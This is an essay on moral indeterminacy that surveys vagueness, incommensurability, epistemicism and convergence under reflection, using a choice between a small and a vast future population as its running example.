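# Moral indeterminacy and the choices that reflection may leave open

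## What it means for a moral question to have no determinate answer

Moral indeterminacy is the thesis that some moral questions have no correct answer. A question is indeterminate when nothing, known or unknown, makes one answer correct, which distinguishes it from a hard question whose answer nobody has found. Philosophers disagree about whether any moral questions are indeterminate and, if some are, which. This matters because hopes for the long-term future often rest on the idea that people who think carefully enough will work out what to aim for. Even perfect reasoning about an indeterminate question would leave people with a choice to make.

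Consider a choice between a small future, in which ten billion people live excellent lives, and a vast one, in which a trillion people live modest lives that are worth living, but not by much. The philosopher Derek Parfit made comparisons of this kind famous in the 1980s, and they still divide people who know the arguments well. Suppose that everyone with a say knows all the facts about both populations, has heard every argument, has thought about the question for as long as they like, and has made no logical errors. Some still favour the small future and others the vast one. What could explain their disagreement?

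### Four explanations of a lasting disagreement

Perhaps one future really is better, and the people who favour the other are mistaken. *Indeterminate Oughts*, by J. Robert G. Williams, describes the general situation, in which there is something an agent ought to do but the agent knows too little to tell what it is. This is usually called moral uncertainty, which means not knowing the answer to a moral question that may well have one. Moral realists, who believe in moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, tend to explain disagreement this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists the causes they usually cite, including factual mistakes, self-interest, prejudice and too little systematic reflection. Parfit added that people have practised secular moral reasoning for only a short time, so present disagreement is weak evidence about where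 that reasoning will lead. The example above rules out most of these causes by stipulation, but not the possibility that there is an answer no amount of reflection could reach.

Or the question may have no answer. Then neither side has overlooked anything about the two populations. If they are making a mistake, it is overconfidence, because each insists that its favourite is definitely better when neither population definitely is.

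A relativist would say that the answer depends on who is asking. On the crudest version, "the vast future is better" describes the speaker's attitudes, so one person can say it truly while another truly denies it. Each person's question then has an answer, which further reflection might help them find, but no answer holds for both. The standard objection is that this treats a real dispute as two people talking about themselves. Many relativists reply that the conflict lies in what the parties want, and the reply has some force here, since only one future can happen.

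The last explanation is that people may lack the motivation to act on their moral beliefs. Everyone might agree that the vast future is better, and some might still choose the small one. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, explains how this could happen. On "externalist" views of moral judgement, a person can sincerely believe that an act is right and feel no motivation to do it, much as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. "Internalists" hold that a moral belief always carries some motivation. This gives people a reason to avoid learning a moral truth that would require them to make a sacrifice, even though internalism seems the more hopeful view.

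These four situations can look identical to an observer, because in each of them well-informed people go on making different choices. But the situations call for different responses. More inquiry might uncover a hidden answer, but it would be wasted on a question that has none. Where values differ, each person can learn through inquiry what they care about, and people who lack motivation need an incentive or a change of heart.

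It is also hard to show that any real disagreement would last under ideal conditions. One well-known candidate comes from the social psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They traced the difference to a "culture of honour", brought by settlers from herding societies, that permits harsh responses to small insults. The philosopher John Doris and colleagues argue that no factual error seems to lie behind this difference, so it might survive full information. Critics answer that nobody has shown it would survive sustained, systematic reflection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The critics are probably right that the case is unproven, but proving it would be difficult because philosophers do not agree on what counts as reflecting well.

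### Borderline cases

The most familiar model for a question without an answer is vagueness. A term is vague when it has borderline cases. Dougherty's example in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* is Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in string. A blind, day-old cat is clearly a kitten and a fifteen-year-old cat clearly is not. Cornelius is a borderline case, and knowing more about him would not settle whether he is a kitten.

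Dougherty's moral case has the same shape. A single fertilised cell grows in an artificial incubator until it is a child who could survive outside. At the start, most people would give it a lower moral status than a cat. By the end its status is far higher. Yet it seems absurd that there should be one millisecond, or one strand of protein, at which the status changes. Anyone who denies that there is such a point runs into an old paradox, the sorites:

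1. It is permissible to end the life of the single cell rather than the life of a cat.
2. If that is permissible at one stage of development, it is still permissible a millisecond later.
3. The cell develops continuously into a three-year-old child.
4. So it is permissible to end the life of a three-year-old child rather than the life of a cat.

Each premise looks acceptable on its own, but the conclusion is monstrous. Most theories of vagueness are attempts to explain what is wrong with the second premise.

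Some borderline cases can be settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry uses the example of a boy who looks borderline obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index, which may settle the matter. He is an *absolute* borderline case only if no possible method would settle it. It is easy to mistake one kind of case for the other. Anatomists can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable. Someone who wrongly declares a question indeterminate stops looking for the answer too early, and in ethics that error could have serious consequences.

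Philosophers also disagree about what vagueness is. On a semantic account, speakers have never settled whether "kitten" covers borderline cases like Cornelius, so the sentence "Cornelius is a kitten" has no determinate truth value. On a metaphysical account, the world itself is unsettled. On an epistemic account, there is a sharp boundary between kittens and older cats, but nobody can know where it lies. If the epistemic account is right, borderline questions have answers, and vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Finding vagueness in ethics would therefore prove that some moral questions are indeterminate only if a semantic or metaphysical account of that vagueness is right.

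### Sharpenings

A sharpening is one permissible way of making a vague term precise. "Kitten" could mean a cat under nine months old, or under eighteen months, or anything between. It could not mean a cat under ten years old, because that would misclassify clear cases. John Broome, in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), uses a rule that goes back to the logician Kit Fine. A claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is true on none, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. If Cornelius is a borderline case, "Cornelius is a kitten" is indeterminate. "Cornelius either is or is not a kitten" is still definitely true, because it is true on every sharpening, even though neither half of it is definitely true.

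Comparisons can be vague too. Dougherty borrows the example of Alfred, who has 1,000 hairs spread across his head, and Bert, who has 1,500 bunched above his ears. Which of them is balder depends on how much weight number and coverage each get, and the ordinary usage of "balder" does not fix that.

The word "better" might work in the same way. Suppose that nothing settles how many modest lives match one excellent life, and that every rate from 50 to 500 (invented numbers) is permissible. Dividing the size of the vast population by the rate gives the equivalent number of excellent lives, which we can compare with ten billion. The verdict depends on how many modest lives there are.

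| Modest lives in the vast future | Rates at which the vast future is better | "The vast future is better" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | Below 1,000, so every permissible rate | Determinately true |
| 1 trillion | Below 100, so some permissible rates | Indeterminate |
| 200 billion | Below 20, so no permissible rate | Determinately false |

This toy model shows that indeterminacy can be limited to some cases, since someone who thinks the middle row has no answer can still be certain about the other two. But the model oversimplifies in two ways. It assumes that enough modest lives always outweigh the excellent ones, which many people reject. It also gives the permissible range sharp ends at 50 and 500, when in practice it would be unclear where the unclear cases begin.

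Treating "better" or "wrong" like "kitten" raises a deeper worry. Someone agonising over an act that seems borderline wrong might learn from a linguistic anthropologist that, on closer study of local usage, the word "wrong" definitely applies to it. As Dougherty notes, it is doubtful that this should end the agonising. Facts about usage can settle what to call Cornelius because so little depends on the label. A defender of moral indeterminacy therefore needs the range of sharpenings to come from something more important than usage, such as several moral standards with equal claim to be the one that matters, or moral facts that are themselves unsettled.

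### The small-improvement test

When two options are hard to compare, a tempting thought is that they must be about equally good, so that a coin toss would do. There is a simple test for this. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. Now improve the legal career slightly, say with a modest rise in salary. If the two careers had been exactly equal in value, the improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, just as adding a gram to one side of a balanced scale must tip it. Yet most people do not find that the rise settles the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry sets the argument out in general form:

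- A is neither better nor worse than B.
- A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
- A+ is not better than B.
- Therefore A and B are not equally good, and none of the three ordinary relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between them.

Options are incommensurate when neither seems better and they do not seem equally good. The two futures may be incommensurate. Curing one mild headache in the small future would make it better, but hardly anyone who was torn between the futures would then feel that the choice was settled.

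The test is good at ruling out equality. Its full conclusion is more doubtful, because it depends on the first premise, and a person who cannot see which career is better may only be ignorant. Vagueness can also produce the same pattern. If the value of the small future in the toy model rises by one per cent, the future with a trillion modest lives is better at rates below about 99 instead of 100. Each future is still better at some permissible rates, so the improved small future is still not determinately better. Yet at any one rate, either one future is better or the two are equal. There is a separate dispute over whether incommensurate options are vaguely related, cannot be compared at all, or stand in a fourth relation that Ruth Chang calls parity.

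Whichever theory is correct, incommensurate options give us reason to doubt that values form a complete ordering, which is a ranking in which, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Lengths and weights can be ordered this way. Andersson and Herlitz point out that much moral theory assumes some available act is always at least as good as every alternative, and without a complete ordering there may be no such act.

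### Reflection and convergence

Idealised reflection is the process of forming values with full information, ample time and no errors of reasoning. People who hope that thought will settle moral questions usually have this kind of thought in mind. Realists see it as a way of finding the truth. On another view, what a person should value simply is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. Joe Carlsmith examines this view in *On the limits of idealized values* and names indeterminacy among its problems.

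One source of that problem is path dependence, where the result of reflection varies with its starting point or the order in which it proceeds. Someone who adopts the principle that more happy people are always better, and only later pictures the trillion modest lives, may accept the vast future as a surprising result, while someone who pictures those lives first may reject the principle. Neither has to make a mistake. Forethought adds that the procedure itself leaves matters open, such as how much weight to give intuitions against the simplicity of a theory, and how far people are willing to let reflection take them from their original values.

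For a realist, path dependence shows that reflection is fallible, because at least one of these people has reached the wrong answer. If idealised reflection is instead what makes an answer correct, then a person whose reflection could properly have ended at either verdict has no single correct answer.

Convergence happens when different people or societies reach the same values through reflection. Forethought doubts that present agreement predicts much convergence. It compares this to two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. In this analogy, humanity has walked only ten metres so far. The analogy is useful, but it assumes that nothing guides people towards the same values. If there is a moral truth and reflection tends towards it, even people who start with very different values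 could converge.

People may agree on a moral question for reasons unrelated to truth. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Whatever the merits of the change, pressure explains a good part of it. A question can also have an answer on which people never converge, because the evidence is too limited to settle it. Convergence and truth are therefore less tightly connected than in the common-sense picture that *An Alternative to Relativism* describes, on which everyone would converge on the truth about any moral belief under ideal conditions.

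People can also converge when a question has no determinate answer, because they can agree that it is open. Two sensible people who meet Cornelius will soon agree that he is a borderline case of a kitten. Dougherty reports that some realists, among them Russ Shafer-Landau, distinguish disagreeing from failing to agree. Two people disagree if one says that Cornelius is a kitten and the other says that he is not. If both think there is no determinate answer, they have failed to agree that he is a kitten, but they do not disagree.

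Fierce disagreement is a poor sign of indeterminacy, because competent inquirers facing an indeterminate question should notice that it is indeterminate and become less confident. Several critics have objected that the moral issues people dispute most fiercely are not the ones that look most like borderline cases. The objection has weight, but it assumes that indeterminacy is easy to spot. People can also disagree about whether a question has a determinate answer, and that disagreement may be as stubborn as the original dispute.

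A residual choice is a choice still open after reflection has settled all it can. One would remain if a question had no answer, or had an answer that no reflection could reach. A group also faces one together when its members have each found a different answer. The case of Cornelius leaves no residual choice, because nobody has to decide what he is. But the resources that support one of the two futures cannot also support the other, so people who agreed completely that neither is determinately better would still end up with one of them. The values they happened to start with, an arbitrary decision, or a bargain might determine which.

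## The view that every moral question has an answer

Someone who favours the vast future might say that it is in fact better, and that people who disagree are mistaken even if nobody can identify the mistake. Extended to all of morality, this becomes the view that every moral question has an answer, including questions that people will never settle. Its defenders usually believe both that the answers exist and that good enough reflection would find them. These beliefs need different arguments, and the argument that answers exist relies more on logic than on ethics.

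### Boundaries that nobody can find

Epistemicism is an account of vagueness on which people start to be tall at an exact height, though nobody can know what it is. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, grants that many people find this preposterous but warns that it is harder to resist than they might think.

Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends epistemicism about moral terms. The main example comes from an opponent, Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a city park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes. Hawthorne's argument then runs roughly as follows:

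1. Darryl may look away for 1 second.
2. Darryl may not look away for 300 seconds.
3. Suppose that whenever he may look away for some number of seconds, he may also look away for one second more. Then 299 steps lead from 1 second to 300, and premise 2 is false.
4. So there is some number, n, such that Darryl may look away for n seconds but not for n + 1.
5. Nobody can know which number it is.
6. So there is a moral truth that nobody can know.

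Anyone who hopes to find the number can restate the argument using nanoseconds as the unit of time. Hawthorne points out that the argument does not use words like "sharp" or "determinate". It relies only on some obvious claims about Darryl and some standard rules of inference. People who accept the premises but reject the conclusion have to give up one of those rules, and Hawthorne complains that the critics have not offered an alternative logic.

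The argument is good, but it does not establish that there are hidden answers. Someone who explains vagueness by sharpenings, or ways of making a vague word precise, can accept all of it. Every sharpening of "permissible" puts Darryl's limit somewhere between 1 and 300 seconds, so "there is a last permissible second" is true on all of them. But no particular second is the last on every sharpening, so this person can still say that nothing settles where the limit falls. Epistemicists add that one particular second really is the last, which the logic does not establish.

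Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of epistemicism, argues that the boundary is hard to find because of how words get their meanings. The boundary of "bald" depends on how people use the word, and tiny changes in usage would move it. Someone who guesses that baldness means having fewer than 3,832 hairs could be right. But if people had spoken slightly differently, the boundary would have been 3,831 and the same guess would have been wrong, so a correct guess is only lucky and does not count as knowledge. Humans have this limitation, but Williamson allows that a creature with far greater powers might know where the boundary lies.

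Schoenfield thinks a moral realist can't use this explanation, because it would let the linguistic anthropologist of the previous section settle moral questions with survey data. Hawthorne replies that Williamson never supposed that anyone could calculate a word's meaning from facts about its use. Besides, knowing which property a word names is different from knowing whether a given act has that property.

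That answers the worry about the anthropologist, but a related one remains. Schoenfield raises it against a theory on which what a vague word refers to is a matter of luck. If slightly different habits of speech would have attached "permissible" to a slightly different property, why should anyone care about the property the word happens to name?

A realist can answer that moral words are unlike "bald". "Orangutan" names a biological kind, and small changes in how people use the word would not change which animals it applies to. Philosophers call such a kind a reference magnet, because a word whose use comes close to fitting the kind will refer to it. If permissibility is also a reference magnet, then, as Hawthorne notes, "permissible" is not vague in Williamson's sense. Our ignorance of Darryl's limit would be ordinary ignorance, like our inability to see the length of a rod to the nearest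 nanometre. Schoenfield agrees that a realist can say this, but only by denying that there is any moral vagueness.

This is probably the best version of the view, since it explains why moral questions seem to matter more than questions about words. It is also a strong claim, because when applied to the two futures it implies that an exact exchange rate between modest lives and excellent ones exists independently of what anyone thinks or says.

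Many philosophers also dislike the idea that a nanosecond could separate innocent conduct from wrongdoing. Cristian Constantinescu objects that Darryl would then deserve praise in one case and blame in another that is almost identical. Hawthorne explores the possibility that the admiration Darryl deserves falls smoothly as he looks away for longer, even though permissibility changes at a single point. Crossing that point would then matter less than the words "permissible" and "impermissible" suggest.

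A hidden boundary can still matter a lot, because people may be far from it without knowing. In the previous section's toy model, one excellent life could match anywhere from 50 to 500 modest ones. If the true rate is 50, a trillion modest lives are worth 20 billion excellent ones, twice as much as the small future. If it is 500, they are worth 2 billion, a fifth as much as the small future. An epistemicist thinks one such rate is correct, and that people who choose the wrong future could be making an enormous mistake.

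### Why "there is no right answer" needs an argument

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people are plainly wrong to conclude, as they often do, that a question has no right answer because they have run out of arguments. In *Objectivity and Truth*, Dworkin (1996) imagines being torn about whether abortion is wicked. He finds arguments on both sides, and after reflection neither set looks stronger. This justifies saying "I am uncertain", but saying that there is no right answer makes the further claim that no reason could tip the balance either way. Dworkin argues that this claim is itself a moral position and needs as much support as "abortion is wicked" or "abortion is not wicked".

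One of Dworkin's examples is Antigone, who in Sophocles' play must decide whether to bury her brother in defiance of the king. For a utilitarian, the right choice is whichever would produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain in the long run. The question of which choice would do that has an answer, even if nobody could work it out. So anyone who says that Antigone's problem has no right answer rejects utilitarianism, along with many other theories, and needs to explain why.

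But Dworkin did not think that every question of value has an answer. He ranked Picasso above Braque, but he denied that either Picasso or Beethoven was the greater genius, and he also denied that they were exactly equal. He argued that artists respond to particular traditions, so only rough comparisons make sense across traditions. He admitted that this argument would not convince everyone and that he might change his mind.

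Dworkin's argument is therefore about the burden of proof, which falls on both sides. If we should be uncertain when we have no reason to favor either answer, a person who insists that one of the two futures *must* be better also needs a reason. The argument works well against people who infer indeterminacy merely from the length of a dispute. It is much weaker against someone with a positive argument for indeterminacy, and the small-improvement test is an attempt to supply one.

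Dworkin also noticed that having to decide can change the question. Suppose Congress orders a statue of the greater artist, Picasso or Beethoven. The agency in charge cannot simply report that neither was greater. It can ask which statue the public would prefer, or which would do more to encourage the arts, and these considerations make it more likely that one choice is best. People who cannot rank the two futures might likewise find that one choice is fairer or more widely acceptable. That would help them choose, but such considerations partly concern the people who are choosing, so a different public could properly reach a different decision about the same two futures.

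### Whether reflection would find the answers

In the 1980s the philosophers Richard Boyd, Peter Railton and David Brink defended forms of moral realism modelled on the natural sciences. Realists of this kind often argue that much moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people who quarrel over the death penalty may both want fewer murders and differ only about whether executions deter murderers. If they agreed about deterrence, much of their quarrel would disappear. A realist who expects convergence has to generalise from such cases. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes the general claim as the view that most apparent moral disagreements are not fundamental and that reasonable people could in principle settle them by argument.

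This is a plausible account of everyday political argument, but it doesn't help with the two futures, where everyone already knows all the facts. In general, the better the argument works, the larger the share of remaining disputes that facts cannot settle. The argument also covers only most cases, which is far short of every case. Boyd himself compared moral goodness to a biological species, and species have borderline members.

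Michael Smith went further in *The Moral Problem* (1994), proposing that a state of affairs is desirable if everyone would want it for its own sake once their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. The theory requires every possible fully rational agent to converge, not just actual people. If everyone alive happened to want only as much pleasure in the world as possible, that would be an accident, and other beings might have agreed on something else. Smith took past moral debate, which had often ended in agreement, as evidence that fully rational agents would converge.

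An example from Parfit helps explain why someone might believe this. A man cares about pain in the usual way, except that he would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. He need not have any facts wrong, yet his preference looks irrational. If reason can correct that desire, perhaps it can correct others. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a forum post, goes much further, arguing that a vastly more intelligent reasoner would conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. But ruling out some bizarre desires still leaves more than one possible set, and neither side in the dispute over the two futures is being irrational in the way this man seems to be.

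The record of past agreement is weak evidence too. Some of it came from pressure, as when the Mormon Church changed its mind about polygamy. Studies such as the one on cultures of honour also count against the prediction. The disputes that argument has settled were probably the easier ones, so they are a poor guide to those that remain.

Sobel (1999) argued in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith had justified neither the claim that reasons for action require rational agents' desires to converge nor the claim that we should expect them to. Lenman argued in *Michael Smith and the Daleks* that people's moral commitments need not presuppose that every rational agent would come to share them.

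Thirty years after the book, Smith agreed that its argument for convergence had failed. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modelled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each adjusts principles and judgements until they fit together, and each finds satisfying replies to the other's objections. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks that morality consists of principles nobody could reasonably reject. To say that either reasoned badly, we would have to know whose starting premises deserved belief. But the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish which moral beliefs are correct, so we cannot use the correct beliefs to pick out the ideal reasoners.

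Smith now argues from the nature of agency. Agents form beliefs and act to satisfy their desires, and some are better at this than others. The best possible agent would do what it had most reason to do in any circumstances. Other agents, or its own later self with different desires, could get in the way. Smith concludes that an ideal agent lives among other ideal agents and that, whatever else they want, they all want everyone to have the capacity to learn and to satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere when others use that capacity.

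A critic could fairly ask why robustness should decide what agents have reason to want. The critic could accept that universal goodwill would make agents more reliable and still deny that anyone without it is open to rational criticism. Even if the argument succeeds, the convergence it supports is, by Smith's account, more limited than the one in the book. Wanting every agent to have certain capacities does not determine how many agents there should be. Ideal agents also have to balance their desires by strength. So Shinger and Shcanlon could both become ideal agents in Smith's sense and still choose different futures.

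### Parfit's mountain

Parfit hoped that moral theories disagree less deeply than they appear to. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and consequentialism condemn the same acts. He suggested that their defenders had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a book chapter on what such agreement would mean, calls this perhaps the most extensive argument yet for the convergence of moral theories.

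The convergence Parfit describes is narrower than his image of traditions climbing the same mountain suggests. The consequentialists he includes are rule-consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would make things go best if people generally followed them. The usual clash with the other traditions comes from act-consequentialists, who judge each act directly by its results, and Parfit only partly reconciled their view with the others.

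One can also reply that the three theories' agreement, even if real, does not amount to convergence. Suppose that the theories condemn exactly the same acts. They would still disagree about why those acts are wrong. A rule-consequentialist says that a lie is wrong because rules against lying make things go best, while a contractualist says that it is wrong because someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. No verdict about a particular case could show which explanation is correct. The chapter calls this situation moral underdetermination, by analogy with scientific theories that fit all the same observations.

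Philosophers can produce such pairs much more quickly by "consequentialising" a theory, which means ranking outcomes so that the acts it forbids always come out worse. If the theory forbids breaking a promise even to prevent two other broken promises, the ranking counts your own broken promise as a worse outcome than the other two. Robert Nozick dismissed a similar manoeuvre as gimmicky, and Paul Hurley objects that the ranking may explain nothing, because the original theory has already supplied the verdicts. The chapter replies that someone could have reached the same ranking independently, and that the charge of gimmickry doesn't apply to Parfit's painstaking argument in any case.

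Underdetermination matters less to people who have to choose than it does to theorists. If every surviving theory forbids an act, they know not to do it, even if they haven't settled why. The bigger problem is that Parfit's agreement doesn't extend to the choice between the two futures. A rule-consequentialist has to know which outcomes are best before working out which rules would bring them about. That includes knowing whether the small future is better than the vast one, which the impossibility theorems of population ethics make hard to determine.

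### Acting on an answer that nobody can find

If epistemicists are right about the toy model, one exact rate between 50 and 500 is correct, and nobody can know which. Some philosophers doubt that a moral fact could be like this. Constantinescu argues that a reason for someone to act must be able to figure in a justification that the person could come to know if their reasoning improved as far as possible. On this view, an answer that no amount of reasoning could reach would not be a reason for anyone to act.

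Hawthorne replies that people can respond to a fact without knowing it. They can know that there is a significant chance of it, worry about it and take precautions. Dworkin gives the example of the Catholic Church's argument that people who are unsure whether a fetus is a person should oppose abortion, because abortion would be so terrible if it were one. That argument might persuade someone who is uncertain, but not someone who is convinced that the question has no answer. Believing in a hidden answer can therefore change what a person should do.

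It changes less in the case of the two futures, because precaution helps most when one mistake would be much worse than the other. Here the possible losses are similar, so neither choice is the safe one. If the true rate is 50, choosing the small future loses the equivalent of 10 billion excellent lives. If it is 500, choosing the vast future loses the equivalent of 8 billion.

People could instead spread their confidence over the possible rates and choose the future with the higher average value, measured in excellent lives. But there is more than one way to spread it:

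| What the person treats as equally likely | Average value of the vast future | Better choice against 10 billion excellent lives |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate from 50 to 500 modest lives per excellent life | 5.1 billion | Small future |
| Every value of a modest life from 1/500 to 1/50 of an excellent one | 11 billion | Vast future |

Both methods look even-handed, and both cover the same range of possibilities. Two people could agree that there is a correct rate and on the range it must fall in, make no errors, and still choose different futures. They would be left with much the same choice as people who thought the question had no answer. The main difference is that they would have reason to fear they had chosen wrongly.

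Hawthorne sees little point in deliberating at length about a case that everyone knows to be borderline, because nobody expects to discover the answer. Someone who thinks that moral words name natural kinds has more reason to keep deliberating. On that view, ignorance of the answer is ordinary ignorance, and better methods of inquiry might reduce it, just as better instruments let people measure a rod more precisely.

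## The view that some comparisons of value are indeterminate

If no hidden fact makes one of the two futures better, we need another account of how they compare. Smaller choices raise the same problem. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. Neither option seems better, and they don't seem equally good. Philosophers who accept these appearances explain them differently. Some think it is false that either option is better, while others think it is vague which one is.

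### Three accounts of incommensurate options

Joseph Raz held that it is false that staying is better, false that leaving is better and false that the two are equally good. He held that no other comparison holds either, so the options are incomparable. He thought this happens mainly because our standards do not fix how every combination of merits ranks against every other. According to *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu 2011), most philosophers have followed Raz.

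Ruth Chang agrees that the three ordinary comparisons are false but thinks the options can still be compared. In one of her examples, Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity, and she holds that parity is as much a positive relation as "better" or "equally good". Elson explains in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that this idea is attractive because, if options on a par are comparable, some choices that seemed beyond the reach of reason may not be.

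John Broome thinks that "better" has borderline cases, as "red" and "bald" do, and that the student's choice is one of them. Staying is better on some ways of making "better" precise and leaving is better on others, but on every one of them staying is either better than leaving, worse, or equally good. Broome calls this soft incommensurateness in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. Raz and Chang believe that all three comparisons are determinately false, which would make the options hard incommensurate.

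| Claim about the student | Raz | Chang | Broome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying is better | False | False | Indeterminate |
| Leaving is better | False | False | Indeterminate |
| One option is better or they are equally good | False | False | True |
| How the options compare | They do not | They are on a par | In one of the three ordinary ways, but nothing settles which |

The accounts differ over what people could learn by reflecting. If Raz or Chang is right about the two futures, people who think hard enough could know that neither is better. If Broome is right, they could know only that neither is *determinately* better, because it isn't determinately true that neither is better.

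### The collapsing principle

There might be both kinds, with borderline cases surrounding a core of hard cases, but Broome argued in the 1990s that this combination is impossible.

The argument compares one fixed option with a series of options that get steadily better. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* uses a philosophy job and a series of banking jobs with rising salaries. For the person choosing, the philosophy job is clearly better than a banking job that pays $10,000 a year and clearly worse than one that pays $1 million. For many salaries in between, neither job seems better.

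Broome relied on a rule called the collapsing principle:

> If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.

Broome meant the rule to cover every comparative, including "redder" and "greater". Constantinescu quotes the example he used to support it. Canberra names its suburbs after great Australians, and each new suburb goes to the greatest Australian without one. Suppose the candidates are Exe and Wye. Wye is definitely not greater than Exe, but it is indeterminate whether Exe is greater than Wye. Exe should plainly get the suburb. Since the suburb is awarded only for greatness, Broome concluded that Exe must be greater.

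Now apply the principle to the jobs, with the salaries from Elson's version of the argument:

1. Suppose that the philosophy job is hard incommensurate with every banking job that pays between $100,000 and $150,000. Then it is false that the philosophy job is better than the $150,000 job.
2. Suppose also that this zone has a blurred upper edge, so that it is indeterminate whether the $151,000 job is better than the philosophy job or still incommensurate with it. Then it is not false that the $151,000 job is better.
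3. The $151,000 job is better than the $150,000 job. If the philosophy job were better than the $151,000 job, it would also be better than the $150,000 job, which step 1 denies. So it is false that the philosophy job is better than the $151,000 job.
4. By the collapsing principle, steps 2 and 3 imply that the $151,000 job is better than the philosophy job.
5. But according to step 2 that is indeterminate, so the two suppositions contradict each other.

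A similar argument works at the lower edge. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore accept either a hard zone with perfectly sharp edges or no hard zone. Sharp edges are difficult to believe in, because a raise of one dollar could turn a job that is determinately not better into one that determinately is. So Broome gave up the hard zone. A view with vagueness but no hard zone avoids the argument if every borderline case is borderline in both directions, because in those cases it is never false that the philosophy job is better, and the principle does not apply.

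Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, points out that even if the principle is true, the argument rules out only pairs of options that are *determinately* hard incommensurate. It could still be indeterminate whether a pair is hard incommensurate.

### Counterexamples to the principle

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, called the principle dubious and gave counterexamples, one of which has become standard. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. Suppose it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, though it certainly doesn't make anyone a worse one. Then it is false that Beth is better and indeterminate whether Alf is, which the principle rules out.

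Broome replied that the example assumes what it needs to prove, namely that it can be indeterminate whether a feature counts at all. Constantinescu suggested limiting the principle to terms whose criteria are settled.

Elson found a case that neither reply can handle. Elson prefers to take holidays in large countries but does not otherwise care about size, so Russia's being larger than the United States does not make it a better destination. Ireland is not large, China is, and France is a borderline case. The three are equally attractive in other ways. It is false that Ireland is better than France, and not false that France is better than Ireland. By the principle, France is better, which could only be because France is large. But it is also false that France is better than China, and indeterminate whether China is better than France. By the principle, China is better, which could only be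 because France is not large, so the principle implies a contradiction.

Broome now accepts this counterexample and no longer claims that the principle holds in every case. He adds that the counterexample depends on a contrived preference and contains no hard incommensurateness, so the principle may still hold for ordinary comparisons. Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, propose a weaker version, which concludes only that x is at least as good as y. This version avoids Elson's contradiction and, if true, would still rule out hard incommensurateness. Broome sees no reason to believe it once the original has failed. Andersson had already concluded in *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015) that the debate would end in stalemate unless someone found a better argument for the principle.

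The Canberra example shows who should get the suburb, not who is greater, so it does not supply that argument. Giving the suburb to Exe is right on some sharpenings and, if the two are incommensurate on the rest, not clearly wrong on any. This is enough to justify the award, but it does not make Exe the greater Australian.

### A model that allows both kinds

The counterexamples show that Broome's original argument fails, but they don't show that hard and soft incommensurateness can coexist. Rabinowicz built a model in which they do.

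This view starts from the idea that facts about value are facts about which preferences are appropriate. One option is better than another if we are required to prefer it. Two options are equally good if we are required to be indifferent between them, and on a par if we may prefer either. A preference here is a disposition to choose, so someone can prefer Mozart to Michelangelo without believing that Mozart was the better artist.

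One option is better than another if it comes higher in every ranking of the options that a person may permissibly have. The two are on a par if one comes higher in some of these rankings and lower in others. Vagueness arises when it is unclear which rankings are permissible.

Rabinowicz's own example compares populations, but the model also fits the jobs. Take the philosophy job, a banking job that pays $125,000 and one that pays $151,000. Every permissible ranking puts the higher salary above the lower one, which leaves five possibilities. Suppose there are two sharpenings of "permissible", one strict and one lenient:

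| Ranking, best first | Strict sharpening | Lenient sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| $151,000, philosophy, $125,000 | Permissible | Permissible |
| $151,000, $125,000, philosophy | Permissible | Permissible |
| $151,000, then the other two tied | Permissible | Permissible |
| Philosophy and $151,000 tied, then $125,000 | Not permissible | Permissible |
| Philosophy, $151,000, $125,000 | Not permissible | Permissible |

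On both sharpenings, a person may rank the philosophy job above or below the $125,000 job, so the two are determinately on a par. The $151,000 job is above the philosophy job in every permissible ranking on the strict sharpening but not on the lenient one, so it is indeterminate whether the $151,000 job is better. It is false on both sharpenings that the philosophy job is better. The collapsing principle rules out this combination, but the model is consistent.

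The model shows that the two kinds are compatible. Whether any real options are on a par depends on whether people are permitted to prefer either one, and a defender of the vagueness view can deny that this is ever determinately true.

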